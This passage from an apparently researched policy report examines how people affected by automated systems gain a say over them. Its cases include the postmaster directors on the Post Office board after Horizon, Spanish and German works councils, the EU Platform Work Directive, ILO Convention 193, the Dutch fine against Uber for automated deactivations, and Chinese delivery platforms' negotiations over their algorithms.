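The royal commission that investigated the scheme reported in July 2023. It recommended that the government consult the main advocacy bodies before starting projects that change the social security system, and that it consider creating a reference group to report on the experiences of people receiving income support. Unlike the Dutch committee's remit, these proposals covered deployment, and consulting people before a project starts would avoid the late timing that frustrated the Dutch parents. Neither proposal included a veto. The government accepted both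 at least in principle in November 2023, but that doesn't show that claimants have since influenced a system.

### Two postmasters on the Post Office board

Horizon was the accounting software in British post offices, not an AI system. It recorded each branch's transactions and calculated how much cash and stock the branch should hold. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office held the subpostmaster who ran the branch responsible, although software errors could make Horizon show shortfalls that did not exist. Computer Weekly first published the stories of seven subpostmasters in 2009. In all, more than 900 people were convicted in cases that relied on Horizon, and many others paid money they did not owe.

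In 2021 two serving postmasters, Saf Ismail and Elliot Jacobs, won election to the Post Office's board. According to *Postmasters get say in running of Post Office after historic election*, an article in the trade magazine SLR, they were the first to do so in its 360-year history. The Post Office set the criteria and screened the applicants, a recruitment firm and an independent panel reduced the field to six, and serving postmasters voted. The business secretary approved the winners.

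Since only serving postmasters could vote, people who had lost their branches because of Horizon had no say in who filled the seats. Ismail, however, had experienced the problem himself. *First Witness Statement of Sarfaraz Gulam Ismail* (2024) describes an unexplained drop of £4,000 to £5,000 in the recorded cash-machine balance at one of his branches in 2016. The Post Office took the money from his pay, and his compensation claim was still open eight years later.

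### What Ismail told the inquiry

In September 2024, Ismail told the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2024) that the other non-executive directors, who sit on the board but do not manage the company, had welcomed him. He said senior managers had been more hostile. According to Ismail, the former head of personnel told him that the chief executive, Nick Read, found the postmasters "too awkward, too challenging" and wanted to reverse their appointment. This claim needs some caution because it is second-hand and she later made a formal complaint against Read.

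Ismail also gave evidence about events he experienced directly. In Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *24 September 2024* (2024), the transcript of his second day, he says the company's communications director told the two men in November 2021 not to communicate with other postmasters. Their voters later asked what the point of having them was. In 2024, the company also did not invite them to events it organised to listen to postmasters.

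The two directors also lacked information, so being on the board did not give them a close view of redress. Some board papers ran to more than 800 pages, and until recently the directors could not see papers from committees they did not sit on. Ismail had no seat on the committee overseeing compensation for Horizon shortfalls, and he did not list it among Jacobs's committees.

In spring 2024 Fujitsu, which supplies Horizon, complained to Read that Post Office investigators were still presenting the Post Office as a "victim". The investigators wanted a statement on the reliability of Horizon data for a police case against a branch. Read replied that the Post Office was no longer prosecuting anyone and was only assisting the police. The dispute was about whether the Post Office was repeating the conduct behind the scandal. Ismail learned of the letters when the inquiry sent him its documents.

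Most of this is one director's account, but a June 2024 board review by the accountancy firm Grant Thornton supports part of it. The reviewers reported a perception that a small group of directors made some decisions informally, without the others. They also wrote that the postmasters could be seen as "activists" rather than as part of the team. Someone who worked with the Dutch parents had similarly complained to Kalf and Smit that the committee could not be both activist and advisory. In both cases, insiders faulted people for persisting, even though their role was to raise problems that the organisation had ignored.

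The postmasters did change some things. Ismail says that he and Jacobs pushed until the company let postmasters bring a legal representative when it investigated them. They also warned that staff who had once investigated or suspended postmasters now worked in the unit handling compensation. The company began reviewing the past roles of its staff in July 2023, though Jacobs was still complaining about slow progress in February 2024.

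Ismail's most telling success came from a routine check of the board's records. In October 2023, he, Jacobs and other directors refused to accept a proposed approach to police investigations of postmasters and asked the head of investigations to return with examples. In June 2024, Ismail noticed that the board's action log listed the item as closed. He compared the log with the minutes and wrote to the chair, who agreed that the log was wrong and reopened the matter. A one-off consultation could not have caught the error, but Ismail was still on the board eight months later.

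### Did postmasters gain power over Horizon's replacement?

Unlike the Dutch parents, the postmasters had a formal role in deployment. The Post Office was building a new branch system, and its board had to approve any spending above £5 million. The postmasters saw demonstrations of the system, gave feedback and voted on budgets.

Most of their practical suggestions were not adopted. Both wanted screens facing customers, who could then see what the clerk was entering and catch mistakes, but managers told them there was no money. They also suggested that clerks print postage at the counter, which would have reduced the stocks of stamps that branches had to count and account for. Ismail says there was no interest in it. Asked whether the board had listened to him about the new system, he replied "Clearly not." The inquiry's lawyer pointed out that board minutes from March 2023 recorded his views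 and suggested that he had some influence. But the minutes also record a senior manager arguing against changing the scope at that stage.

The larger problem was that the board depended on managers for its facts. Ismail says the system's projected cost rose from £280 million to more than £1 billion during his time there. In late 2023 the directors approved about £30 million of equipment after managers told them that they had to decide and were getting a good deal. By mid-2024 the equipment was in storage, the system still had many bugs, and its launch looked years away. As board members, the two postmasters shared formal responsibility for the purchase, which Ismail came to think was probably wrong.

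He had a little more success over the old system. When managers proposed extending Fujitsu's contract by five years, he argued for a shorter commitment with yearly options. The deputy chief executive agreed to look into a break clause after three years.

### A board seat and a panel seat compared

British company law requires directors to use independent judgement, so a postmaster on the board cannot simply vote as postmasters instruct. Directors must consider other people's interests, but they must act in the way they believe will make the company succeed for its shareholders, and the Post Office's only shareholder is the government. When the inquiry's lawyer suggested that this created a conflict over pay, Ismail answered that his duty to see the company well run included seeing postmasters well treated. That will often be true, but it is harder to maintain when fair treatment is expensive,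 for example when money for customer-facing screens would have to come from another part of the budget.

Directors generally have to keep company information confidential. Ismail says a senior manager told him in 2024 that colleagues were uncomfortable dealing with him and Jacobs because they had been "going to the press". Dutch committee members serve in a personal capacity and owe no such duty to the ministry, so they could tell a newspaper that the redress operation was failing. But the Dutch parents had no vote. If a ministry wanted to buy £30 million of equipment for an unfinished system, they could object but not help to block the payment.

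Two votes on a board of about ten can't block much, so a board seat is probably useful mainly for access to papers and the right to question managers. The Post Office made the seats less useful by withholding some papers and discouraging contact with the people the two men were there to understand. The job also took Ismail about ten days a month, although it was advertised as two. He was financially exposed too, because he ran seven branches for the company he was supposed to oversee. When he gave evidence, he had stepped back from the board while the Post Office investigated him over a matter unrelated to Horizon or shortfalls. His evidence doesn't show that the investigation was retaliation, but an ordinary outside director would not have been in that position.

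The Horizon Compensation Advisory Board, which advised ministers on compensation for Horizon victims, had no victims as members. It consisted of two academics and two parliamentarians who had campaigned for postmasters. In late 2023 it urged the government to overturn the convictions as a group, and Parliament did so in 2024, after a television drama had caused a public outcry. Because this required legislation, the members' political access, which few victims could match, may have mattered more than first-hand experience. The board's remit, like that of the Dutch committee, was redress.

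The Post Office announced further reforms in November 2024, including a postmaster panel and a consultative council. These give more postmasters a place to raise problems, but unlike the board, neither body can vote on spending. Ismail and Jacobs had earlier proposed electing two more postmaster directors, who would serve alongside them for 18 months to learn the job before the two left. According to Ismail, the board and senior managers rejected the idea.

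## What say do platform workers in Europe have over the algorithms that manage them?

Delivery riders in Europe who are employees can elect a works council whose rights come from law. This can give them a firmer basis than the two postmasters had, who owed their board seats to a decision by the organisation they were overseeing. In Spain, a works council's rights include information about algorithms, and in Germany they include co-determination over monitoring technology. Riders and drivers whom a platform treats as self-employed usually have no works council, so they depend more on courts and regulators.

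### Spain's right to information

Spain passed the Rider Law (Royal Decree-Law 9/2021) in May 2021, after about 50 court rulings on whether couriers were employees. Most of the rulings favoured the couriers. The law entitled couriers to employment contracts. It also gave works councils throughout the private sector the right to know the parameters, rules and instructions of algorithms that affect working conditions or people's chances of getting and keeping a job.

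A Spanish works council facing the hypothetical cut from 40 to 34 minutes per delivery could use this right to ask how the software sets the limit and how lateness affects a rider's hours. But this is only a right to be informed, so the platform doesn't have to consider the council's response.

Works councils have used the right unevenly. *Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Management at work* (Godino, Junte and Molina, 2023) describes an early attempt at Glovo, a food-delivery platform. In October 2022 its works council, most of whose members came from the union CC.OO., asked management to provide the information within 15 days. The study does not report a reply. The union also wrote a guide and a standard request form for its representatives at other companies. At a train factory that the researchers visited, about 90% of the workforce belonged to a union, but the works council had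 never asked what happened to the data from new production software. Council members said they had other priorities.

### The algorithm commission at Just Eat

Just Eat was the first delivery platform in Spain to employ its own couriers and the first to sign a collective agreement. Six company representatives and seven union officials negotiated the agreement and signed it on 17 December 2021. The union officials came from national federations because the couriers' local works councils were new and weak.

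The agreement went further than the Rider Law. Just Eat had to tell workers' representatives what information its software used to organise work, such as contracted hours, preferred hours and previous days off. It also had to keep a minimum of human supervision and avoid collecting data that could violate fundamental rights, such as a courier's sex or nationality. The two sides agreed to form an "algorithm commission" within 90 days, by mid-March 2022. It was meant to be a standing body that would make sure the representatives received the information, but it would have no power to change the software. Two years after the agreement, Godino and colleagues found that the commission still did not exist.

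Couriers had many issues to raise with such a body. Just Eat's dispatch software, Scoober, offers each order to a courier based on location. It calculates a time limit for reaching the restaurant and, after pick-up, another for reaching the customer, each generally about ten minutes. It records the courier's time at each stage and sends the results to local coordinators, who may message slow couriers while they are riding. Couriers usually start on 12 or 16 hours a week, and coordinators tell them that good results can earn them a contract with more hours. Breaks that a coordinator has not approved count against them. Couriers and their representatives blamed the pace of work for many traffic accidents.

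Scoober did not account for Barcelona's hills when it calculated times there. Workers' representatives repeatedly asked the company to correct this, but they knew of no change. They also lacked the information to argue about the calculation in detail. One representative in Valencia, when asked how Scoober set its times, could only suppose that the company "must have done a study".

The study is small and one-sided. Between March 2022 and March 2023, the researchers interviewed four works council members and two other couriers at Just Eat in Valencia and Barcelona. They also spent five days in December talking with employees in the city that elected the first works council. Managers did not agree to interviews, so the study lacks the company's explanation for the missing commission. Just Eat could also have adjusted the times for hills without telling anyone. Valencia representatives claimed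 that the company deliberately recorded couriers as late when they were not, but the researchers could not check this.

The finding about the commission is firmer, since the unions had signed the agreement and would presumably have known if the commission had met. It describes the situation in late 2023, and the two sides may have formed a commission later. But for at least those two years, couriers had no forum in which to discuss the hills, despite a written promise with a deadline.

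### What the EU directive adds

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, gives employed platform workers more say over the algorithms that manage them. Their representatives have a right to be consulted before some changes and a role in checking systems already in use. Representatives of self-employed workers have fewer rights and can use them only to protect those workers' personal data.

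| Article | What the platform must do | Does it apply to representatives of the self-employed? |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Seek views when assessing risks to personal data, and share the assessment | Yes |
| 9 | Explain its systems in writing before using them, before changes that affect working conditions, and on request | Yes |
| 10 | Evaluate the impact of automated decisions at least every two years, with representatives involved | They can see the results but have no right to take part |
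| 13(2) | Inform and consult before decisions likely to introduce a system or substantially change its use | No |
| 13(3) | Accept an expert of the representatives' choice, and pay if it has more than 250 workers in the country | No |

Article 9 is more specific than the Rider Law: it requires a platform to disclose the main parameters of its decision-making systems, the weight of each, and its grounds for deactivating accounts. If distance counted towards a delivery time but gradient did not, workers' representatives at Just Eat should be able to see that in the written disclosure.

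Article 13 of the Platform Work Directive takes its consultation procedure from a 2002 EU directive on consulting employees. Under that procedure, workers' representatives must be able to meet the employer, give an opinion and receive a response with reasons. The platform still makes the decision. The Platform Work Directive does not invalidate a change made without consultation, so each country's law determines whether such a change is valid.

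The directive requires consultation only for "substantial" changes in the use of a system, and it does not define the word. A platform might argue that going from 40 minutes to 34 merely adjusts a setting. It would still have to inform the council in advance, because Article 9 covers any change that affects working conditions, but the council might have to go to court to be consulted.

The right to an expert addresses the problem in Valencia, where representatives were guessing how the software worked. But the representatives must need the expert's help to form an opinion, the cost must be proportionate, and a country may restrict how often they can ask for an expert. A platform with 200 workers in the country has to accept the expert but doesn't have to pay, which could leave a small riders' council without one.

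The evaluation every two years gives a council a chance to reopen a time limit already in force. If the evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination or a breach of workers' rights, the platform must take the necessary steps, which may include changing or abandoning the system. However, the platform runs the evaluation, and the directive does not specify what involving the representatives means. A rise in injuries would not automatically require a change under this article, though Article 12 separately prohibits using automated systems in ways that put undue pressure on workers or endanger their health.

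The strongest rights belong to employees. If the facts show that a platform directs and controls someone's work, Article 5 of the directive presumes that the person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. The directive also defines workers' representatives as bodies such as trade unions, or people freely elected by platform workers, so a driver group whose leaders the company has picked should not qualify.

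### Which countries have adopted it?

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and all but four missed the deadline (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*). The four were Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*). A day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*) had counted three, all of these except Lithuania.

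The other countries are at very different stages. Haász reports that Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status, and that Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had met parts of the directive. About ten more had finished consulting employers and unions or published plans. France was drafting a law, but its labour minister had said it would be late. Simet and Bacciarelli list eight countries that had not published a draft, including Germany and Denmark.

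The delay matters to riders because a worker generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company until the state has turned it into national law. A state that is late can face penalties, but these don't require a company to meet with its riders' council. In 2025, the EU's Court of Justice fined Germany €34 million for its delay over a directive protecting whistleblowers.

Unions also fear that some governments will use the new laws to weaken existing protections, according to Stawiska, though the directive forbids countries from using it as a reason to lower standards. National laws are either new or still missing, so it is too early to know whether consultation under Article 13 will change any algorithm.

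### How German co-determination works

A works council member at the Spanish train factory told Godino and colleagues, "We're not in the codetermination system of Germany." He said management would simply inform the council and go ahead. Germany's Works Constitution Act requires an employer to get the works council's agreement before introducing technology intended to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. German courts apply this rule to any technology capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. An app that records where a rider is and how long each delivery takes would almost certainly be covered.

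Suppose a German platform employs its riders and wants to introduce such an app. The procedure is as follows:

1. The platform explains its plan to the works council and the two sides negotiate. If they agree, they sign a works agreement that binds them both.
2. If negotiations fail, either side can call for a conciliation board. Each side names the same number of members, and together they choose a neutral chair, often a labour court judge. If they can't settle on a chair or on the number of members, a labour court decides.
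3. The board hears both sides and usually looks for a compromise. If there isn't one, the members vote while the chair abstains.
4. If that vote produces no majority, the board discusses the matter again and holds a second vote in which the chair takes part. With equal numbers on each side, the chair will often have the deciding vote.
5. The board's ruling replaces the missing agreement. It has to balance the interests of the business and the employees, and either side has two weeks to argue in court that the board exceeded its discretion.

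The employer pays for the board and may not use the technology until it has an agreement or a ruling. If the employer tries to use it sooner, the council can ask a court to stop it. The chair can vote with either side, so neither has a veto over the final result, but the delay gives the platform a reason to make concessions.

The right is limited to monitoring, so a council has a stronger claim to negotiate over what the app records and how managers use those records than over the 34-minute target. A settlement might let the app time deliveries but bar coordinators from disciplining riders for their delivery times alone. The council may be able to challenge the target through other rights, such as its say in health protection, or negotiate all these issues together while it can still delay the app.

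German law also makes it easier for works councils to get technical help. Normally, a council that wants an expert at the employer's expense has to show that it needs one, which the employer can dispute. Since 2021, the law has presumed this need whenever the council has to assess the introduction or use of AI. Unlike the EU directive, it sets no minimum of 250 workers. The council must still agree with the employer on the choice of expert and the cost, which could cause some delay. The Act also doesn't define AI, so an employer could claim that its dispatch software doesn't count because it merely follows fixed rules.

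### Staff turnover and subcontracting

All of these rights depend on riders being able to elect a council and keep it going. In both Spain and Germany, employees normally need six months' service before they can stand for election to a works council. A CC.OO. representative in Barcelona told Godino and colleagues that many couriers stay only four or five months, which is normally too short to qualify. Council terms last four years, so many of the people who elected a council may leave early in its term, and representatives have to keep starting again with new colleagues.

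The company's own methods may cause some of this turnover. According to the study, Just Eat cut couriers' extra hours when demand fell in the summer and when their results were poor, which pushed them to resign. A courier hoping for a longer contract also has reason to avoid conflict with the coordinator who sees those results. Communication is also difficult. In smaller cities without a works council, the 2021 agreement let unions reach couriers through Scoober's chat, which the company operates. The EU directive requires a private channel that the platform does not monitor.

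The train factory shows how much difference a stable workforce can make. Management there wanted to replace team bonuses with individual ones based on standard times for each task. The works council objected that these times were unrealistic and organised a "pact of no collaboration", in which workers would follow the written instructions exactly. Because the instructions left out necessary steps, no train would have been finished. Management then agreed to pay everyone the bonus whatever their measured performance, pending a final settlement. The workers won this because management depended on their skills, and they did not use their right to information about algorithms. Couriers who work alone and leave within months would find it much harder to organise such a pact.

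Subcontracting can reduce how much of the work a council covers. People outside the company made nearly half of Just Eat's deliveries in Spain. When Just Eat's own couriers were all busy, its software automatically passed orders to platforms such as Stuart and Uber Eats, which had different employment models. If the Barcelona council had won extra delivery time for hills, the company could have sent some of the hilly orders to riders the concession did not cover.

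The problem is greater when a subcontractor employs the riders and the platform runs the app. The subcontractor's works council can negotiate with the subcontractor, which may be unable to change the software. The platform can change it, but the platform's works council does not represent those riders. In Germany, the Bundesrat, the upper house of parliament, called in 2026 for a draft law to implement the directive and suggested requiring delivery platforms to employ riders directly. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) supports a ban on subcontracted labour in food delivery. A ban would at least put the rider, the works council and control of the software in the same company.

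The European Union's approach is less direct. Under the directive, countries must ensure that people who work through intermediaries have the same level of protection as those who contract directly with the platform, where appropriate by making the platform and the intermediary jointly liable. Joint liability works well for unpaid wages, because a rider can claim the money from either company. It is less clear how joint liability would give a subcontractor's works council a meeting with the platform's engineers.

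### What ILO Convention 193 requires

In June 2026 the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency in which governments, employers and workers negotiate labour standards, adopted the first international treaty on platform work. The *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (Convention 193, 2026) covers both employees and the self-employed, although a country may exclude limited categories after consulting employers and workers. The convention requires less of platforms than the EU directive does.

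Under Article 13, countries must require platforms to tell workers, before they start, about automated systems that monitor or evaluate their work or generate decisions about it. Platforms must also explain how far these systems affect working conditions and access to work, and give workers' representatives and organisations the same information. The article does not mention later changes, so a platform that described its timing software when a rider joined might not have to announce the cut to 34 minutes.

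Under Article 14, countries are to ensure "responsible use" of automated systems in line with fundamental rights at work, including collective bargaining. Article 15 lets individual workers obtain, on request, a written explanation of significant decisions that harm their working arrangements and access to work. They can also ask for a review, "as appropriate", of decisions to withhold money or deactivate an account. Platforms must have "appropriate human involvement" in both the explanation and the review.

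The convention does not require platforms to consult workers about their algorithms. Article 24 requires governments to consult employers' and workers' organisations when putting the convention into effect. It also requires governments to protect platforms' commercially sensitive information, and companies may cite this protection when workers' representatives ask for details.

De Stefano (2026), in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*, interprets the text more broadly, arguing that responsible use must include promoting collective bargaining over how automated systems affect matters such as pay, shifts and the intensity of work. Chinese unions and delivery companies already negotiate agreements of this kind. De Stefano advised the workers' side in the talks and had earlier drafted a model convention with procedures for consultation and bargaining over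 algorithms. The adopted text contains no such procedures, so his reading is harder to defend as a description of what states have agreed to do. It could still persuade a government that wants to go further, since the treaty sets only a minimum.

The convention passed by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. Bot Populi reports that the governments of the United States and New Zealand voted against it, and that the United Kingdom, India and Japan were among the fourteen governments that abstained. The treaty takes effect a year after two countries ratify it, so it cannot bind anyone before mid-2027.

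### The Uber fine

Drivers outside any works council have had more success through regulators. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for deactivating drivers' accounts automatically. The case began in 2020, when a French human rights league complained on behalf of more than 170 drivers, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French data protection regulator, CNIL. The Dutch authority handled the case because Uber's European headquarters is in Amsterdam. The authority had already fined Uber €10 million in 2023 for failing to inform drivers properly and €290 million in 2024 for sending personal data outside the EU.

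EU data protection law restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect people. The Dutch regulator found that Uber's systems, with no human involved, had deactivated some drivers temporarily for suspected fraud and others temporarily or permanently for low customer ratings. Uber denies that it ever automated permanent deactivation and plans to appeal, according to Sterling in the Reuters report *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The company says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that the fine is disproportionate because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers only one reason for deactivation in one year, while the case covered incidents from 2018 to 2022.

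Even if an appeal court reduces the fine, it will be larger than any works council could impose. The regulator could also demand evidence, while workers' representatives at Just Eat had to guess how the software worked. Being independent of the workforce also helped the regulator, since it does not lose members when drivers leave the platform.

The drivers started the case, which took six years, but had no vote on its outcome. The fine does not compensate them. PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital rights group that had helped French drivers seek their data, is preparing a class action to seek compensation.

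The regulator was also limited to deciding whether Uber had broken data protection law. It could object that no person had made the decision, but the law does not set the customer rating at which a driver should lose their income. Uber could comply by having an employee review each case, who might apply the same threshold. Before the system starts, a works council with co-determination rights could bargain over how the company uses ratings.

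The Platform Work Directive will give regulators a larger role in enforcing some of the new rights. Data protection authorities will enforce Articles 7 to 11 where personal data is concerned, with fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide turnover. This arrangement does not cover the duty to consult workers' representatives under Article 13. Each country sets its own penalty for breaching that duty, though the penalty must be effective and dissuasive. In many countries, a platform may therefore risk a much larger fine for hiding how its algorithm works than for changing it without consulting workers' representatives.

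## What has negotiation over delivery algorithms in China achieved?

In 2025, Chinese delivery platforms began signing agreements with riders about pay, rest and the algorithms that set delivery times. The All-China Federation of Trade Unions, the country's only legal union federation, drove the talks and is led by the Communist Party. Riders' conditions have improved since then, and in a few cases riders' complaints seem to have led to changes in the software. Regulators and competition between platforms contributed at least as much to the larger improvements as the talks did.

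### The 2020 investigation and the first rules

In September 2020 the magazine Renwu published an investigation of Meituan and Ele.me, which control almost all of China's food delivery market. Sheehan and Du (2022) describe its findings in *How Food Delivery Workers Shaped Chinese Algorithm Regulations*. Time limits were so tight that riders sped and ran red lights to avoid fines for lateness. The apps sometimes sent them against traffic or along routes that led through walls. One rider who sought compensation for a work injury found their account deleted.

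The article drew more than 3 million views on the social network Weibo within a month. The day after it appeared, Meituan gave riders eight minutes of "flexible time", while Ele.me let customers choose to wait five minutes longer. Critics complained that Ele.me was leaving its customers to fix the problem.

In July 2021, seven government agencies told platforms to set delivery time limits with a "moderate" algorithm rather than the "strictest" one. Meituan soon published new details of how it calculates delivery times, according to Caixin's *Meituan Offers Glimpse Into How Takeout Delivery Times Are Set* (2021). In August the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, released draft rules on recommendation algorithms. Most of the draft concerned software that chooses posts and products for users, but one provision would require platforms to protect the pay and rest of the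 workers they dispatch. The final rules took effect on 1 March 2022, according to DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022).

The provision was vague, but it meant both platforms had to register their delivery algorithms with the regulator. In its public entry, Meituan states that it calculates four estimates for each delivery and shows the longest. An employee of one of the two companies confirmed to Sheehan and Du that changing these algorithms had become a top engineering priority.

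Riders helped bring this about by talking to journalists and academics. They had no formal role, and police detained delivery workers who tried to organise strikes. The timing also helped, because the government was starting a crackdown on large technology companies and welcomed criticism of them.

### The Ele.me agreements

Ele.me, since renamed Taobao Instant Commerce, signed an agreement covering Shanghai on 25 April 2025. According to *饿了么举行年度协商算法恳谈会 让算法成为骑手建设美好生活的办法* (2025), a report by the state-media outlet Huanqiu, the agreement has 33 articles and covers the software that prices and assigns orders, estimates delivery times and plans routes. Representatives of the riders and the company signed it, with national, city and district unions as witnesses. Restaurants, customers, academics and security guards also took part in the discussion.

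Nine rider representatives attended. One question was whether a very heavy order should pay the same in a new building with a lift as in an old one with only stairs. *Ease the 'Electronic Whip' on Couriers* (Li, 2025) reports that by December the company was saying that heavy orders and stairs counted for more in its pricing algorithm. This is the company's own account, but the change it describes matches fairly directly what riders asked for.

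A national agreement followed on 10 September. Ele.me had first held nine provincial meetings and collected nearly 10,000 suggestions, which it sorted into 217 issues. Huanqiu's *征集响应万条建议、普惠超400万城市骑士 饿了么签订平台算法和劳动规则协议* (2025) reports that the company had solutions for 72 of these and had responded to another 136 that it was still working on. Eleven riders from nine provinces and cities negotiated on behalf of more than 4 million. (Deep News' *Algorithm Negotiations Safeguard Safety and Fairness for Gig Workers* (2025), an article on an investor site, puts the number of riders at ten.)

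It is unclear who chose the negotiators. China Daily's *Workers have a say on digital rules through collective bargaining* (2025) reports that Shanghai made sure more than 80% of representatives in such talks were front-line workers, but neither it nor Deep News mentions an election. Some of the nine negotiators in Shanghai had become station managers, and at least one of the national negotiators was a team leader. They know the work well, but a station manager also has to get other riders' orders delivered on time. Elections would at least let riders replace negotiators who concede too much.

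The agreement's terms vary in how much they added:

- **Pay.** China Daily lists hourly pay no lower than the local minimum wage as a key term across several platforms. The labour ministry had already extended minimum wage protection to platform workers in February 2024, according to Xinhua's *China publishes guidelines to better protect rights of workers in platform economy* (2024).
- **Insurance.** Ele.me agreed to pay at least half of the pension and medical premiums of riders who complete orders consistently and opt in. Team leaders and award-winning riders get the full amount.
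- **Rest.** The agreement clarified riders' rights to rest. The platform now logs riders off for 20 minutes after 11 hours of continuous deliveries, which is a short break after a very long day.
- **Time limits.** The software was to take more account of traffic controls and weather. China Daily and Deep News report no minimum delivery time.
- **Penalties.** Ele.me agreed to phase out fines for lateness.

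Shanghai has minimum delivery times, but they come from industry guidance issued in 2023. *对市十六届人大四次会议第0958号代表建议的答复* (2026), a reply from the Shanghai Administration for Market Regulation to a member of the city's legislature, explains that platforms should allow at least 30 minutes for trips of up to three kilometres and 45 minutes for trips of three to five. No national or local law sets a figure. The hypothetical platform that wants to cut its limit from 40 minutes to 34 could therefore do so for a two-kilometre trip under the guidance, but for a four-kilometre trip even its 40-minute limit would be too short.

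Late riders no longer pay fines under Ele.me's new system, but they may still earn less. Riders gain points for punctual deliveries and lose them for late ones, and Li reports that better service can bring higher earnings. Similarly, Meituan riders with low safety scores may get fewer orders, according to another reply to a legislator, the Shanghai Administration for Market Regulation's *对市十六届人大四次会议第1220号代表建议的答复* (2026), which says the scores reflect accidents and traffic violations, among other things. The legislator had proposed that platforms also count insurance claims in riders' ratings and tie the number of orders to those ratings, which would give riders hurt at work a reason not to claim.

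### Meituan's advisers and rider meetings

Meituan has relied more on frequent small consultations. By September 2024 it had appointed 214 riders to give it feedback and said it had adopted 410 of their suggestions, according to Sixth Tone's *Meituan Report on Delivery Workforce Provokes Pushback* (2024). That total does not show how many suggestions were minor, such as correcting a map, and how many were major, such as changing a pay rule. In December 2024 the company promised to discuss its algorithms every quarter with riders, restaurants, customers and academics, according to ChinaTravelNews' *Meituan to open up and improve algorithms* (2024).

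裴 (2025) reports in Workers' Daily, the union federation's newspaper, that Meituan had held more than 400 meetings with over 4,000 riders over the previous year. The riders raised more than 180 common problems, and the company had begun fixing over 100 of them. Some riders also tried out new features and rules before the company introduced them everywhere.

One of these problems resembles the dispute over Barcelona's hills. At a meeting in Shanghai in 2024, riders explained that some orders required them to cross the river at night, when the ferries had stopped, and that the app did not allow enough time for the long detour. Meituan's engineers added data on rivers and ferry timetables to the time estimates.

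The riders at these meetings can only advise, and Meituan picks the 214 advisers itself. The 4,000 who attended were about one in 1,900 of the 7.45 million people who delivered for Meituan in a year. A handful of riders can point out that the software does not account for a ferry timetable, but their views are a much weaker basis for deciding whether riders in general would rather have higher pay or more time.

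Meituan also took part in more formal talks in 2025. In Hebei province, three rounds ended with the company and seven rider representatives signing minutes that included a trial of pension subsidies. Meituan later published a national agreement on riders' labour protection. Deep News reports that riders at a forum in Beijing complained that Meituan's rules were too strict compared with other platforms'.

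### A limit on hours that some riders dislike

Since December 2024, Meituan has reminded riders to rest after eight hours of deliveries in a day and logged them off after 12. *“防疲劳”机制实行一年，安全与增收如何兼顾？* (姜 and 甘, 2026), a Workers' Daily article, describes Wan Denghui, a rider whom the system had logged off more than 200 times. He told the newspaper he was less tired and had more time for things he enjoyed. But when orders were plentiful, other riders asked their station manager in Beijing to lift the limit, because they are paid per order.

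According to Meituan, only 0.54% of riders reach the limit on an average day, and riders average five to six hours of deliveries. These figures probably understate the workload of people who depend on the job, because nearly half of Meituan's riders worked fewer than 30 days in the year covered by its 2024 report. Sun Ping, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, surveyed full-time riders across platforms and found that the share working more than ten hours a day rose from 36.5% in 2018 to 62.6% in 2021, according to Sixth Tone. Her surveys predate the limit, so they cannot show whether it works. Meituan counts only the time when a rider has an order, not the time spent waiting, and riders it logs off can open a competitor's app.

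### What the 2026 rules require

In April 2026 China's top Party and government offices published a policy on platform workers. The Next Web's *China orders its apps to stop sending orders to exhausted drivers* reported that platforms would have to consider workers' opinions when designing algorithms, negotiate if a union asked, and supply the information needed for the talks. Together these duties would amount to a substantial right to bargain.

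The official text supports only the first of these claims. *关于加强新就业群体服务管理的意见* (2026), by the General Offices of the CPC Central Committee and the State Council, tells officials to make platforms respect workers' rights to know about, take part in and choose algorithm rules. When platforms change how they assign orders, set prices or estimate times, they should "fully" hear the views of unions and workers' representatives. The policy also calls for regular talks on important matters, with the results made available to workers. It does not require platforms to negotiate at a union's request or to hand over information.

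The text also lacks the minimum wage and the limit on daily hours that The Next Web describes. The article may include provisions from earlier guidelines, since the minimum wage protection dates from 2024.

The new policy therefore gives workers' representatives a right to be heard, but not a right to the reasoned response that the EU Platform Work Directive requires for employees' representatives. It is also an instruction to officials, including a request to speed up work on the laws needed to support it.

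A separate guideline from March 2026 covers the negotiations themselves. *Trade unions to boost gig worker protections* (Zou, 2026) reports that the union federation and government departments provided templates for negotiating orders, pay, hours, time estimates and penalties. The federation planned to help 18 platforms sign company-wide agreements in 2026, covering an estimated 25 million workers. Local unions would check compliance and hold further talks at branches and partner companies.

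Those further talks matter because platforms directly employ less than 1% of China's food delivery riders, according to research by a Beijing legal aid centre that Sixth Tone cites. The Chinese talks start with the platform, so they at least involve the company that can change the app. A European subcontractor's works council may not be able to reach that company.

### Did anyone represent riders independently?

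Riders could not choose a different union to negotiate for them. Human Rights Watch's *Gig Workers in China Need More Than Promises* (2026) points out that Chinese workers have no right to form independent unions and can go to prison for organising. The April 2026 policy also aims to bring Party organisations to all groups of platform workers by 2027 and to guide them to "follow the Party" (translation published by Sinocism, 2026).

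Xiao Shuixian chairs Ele.me's union and is also secretary of the company's Party committee. When China Daily quoted him on the national agreement, he thanked riders on behalf of the company. Riders might reasonably wonder whether he represented them or the company, though this doesn't prove that he neglected their interests.

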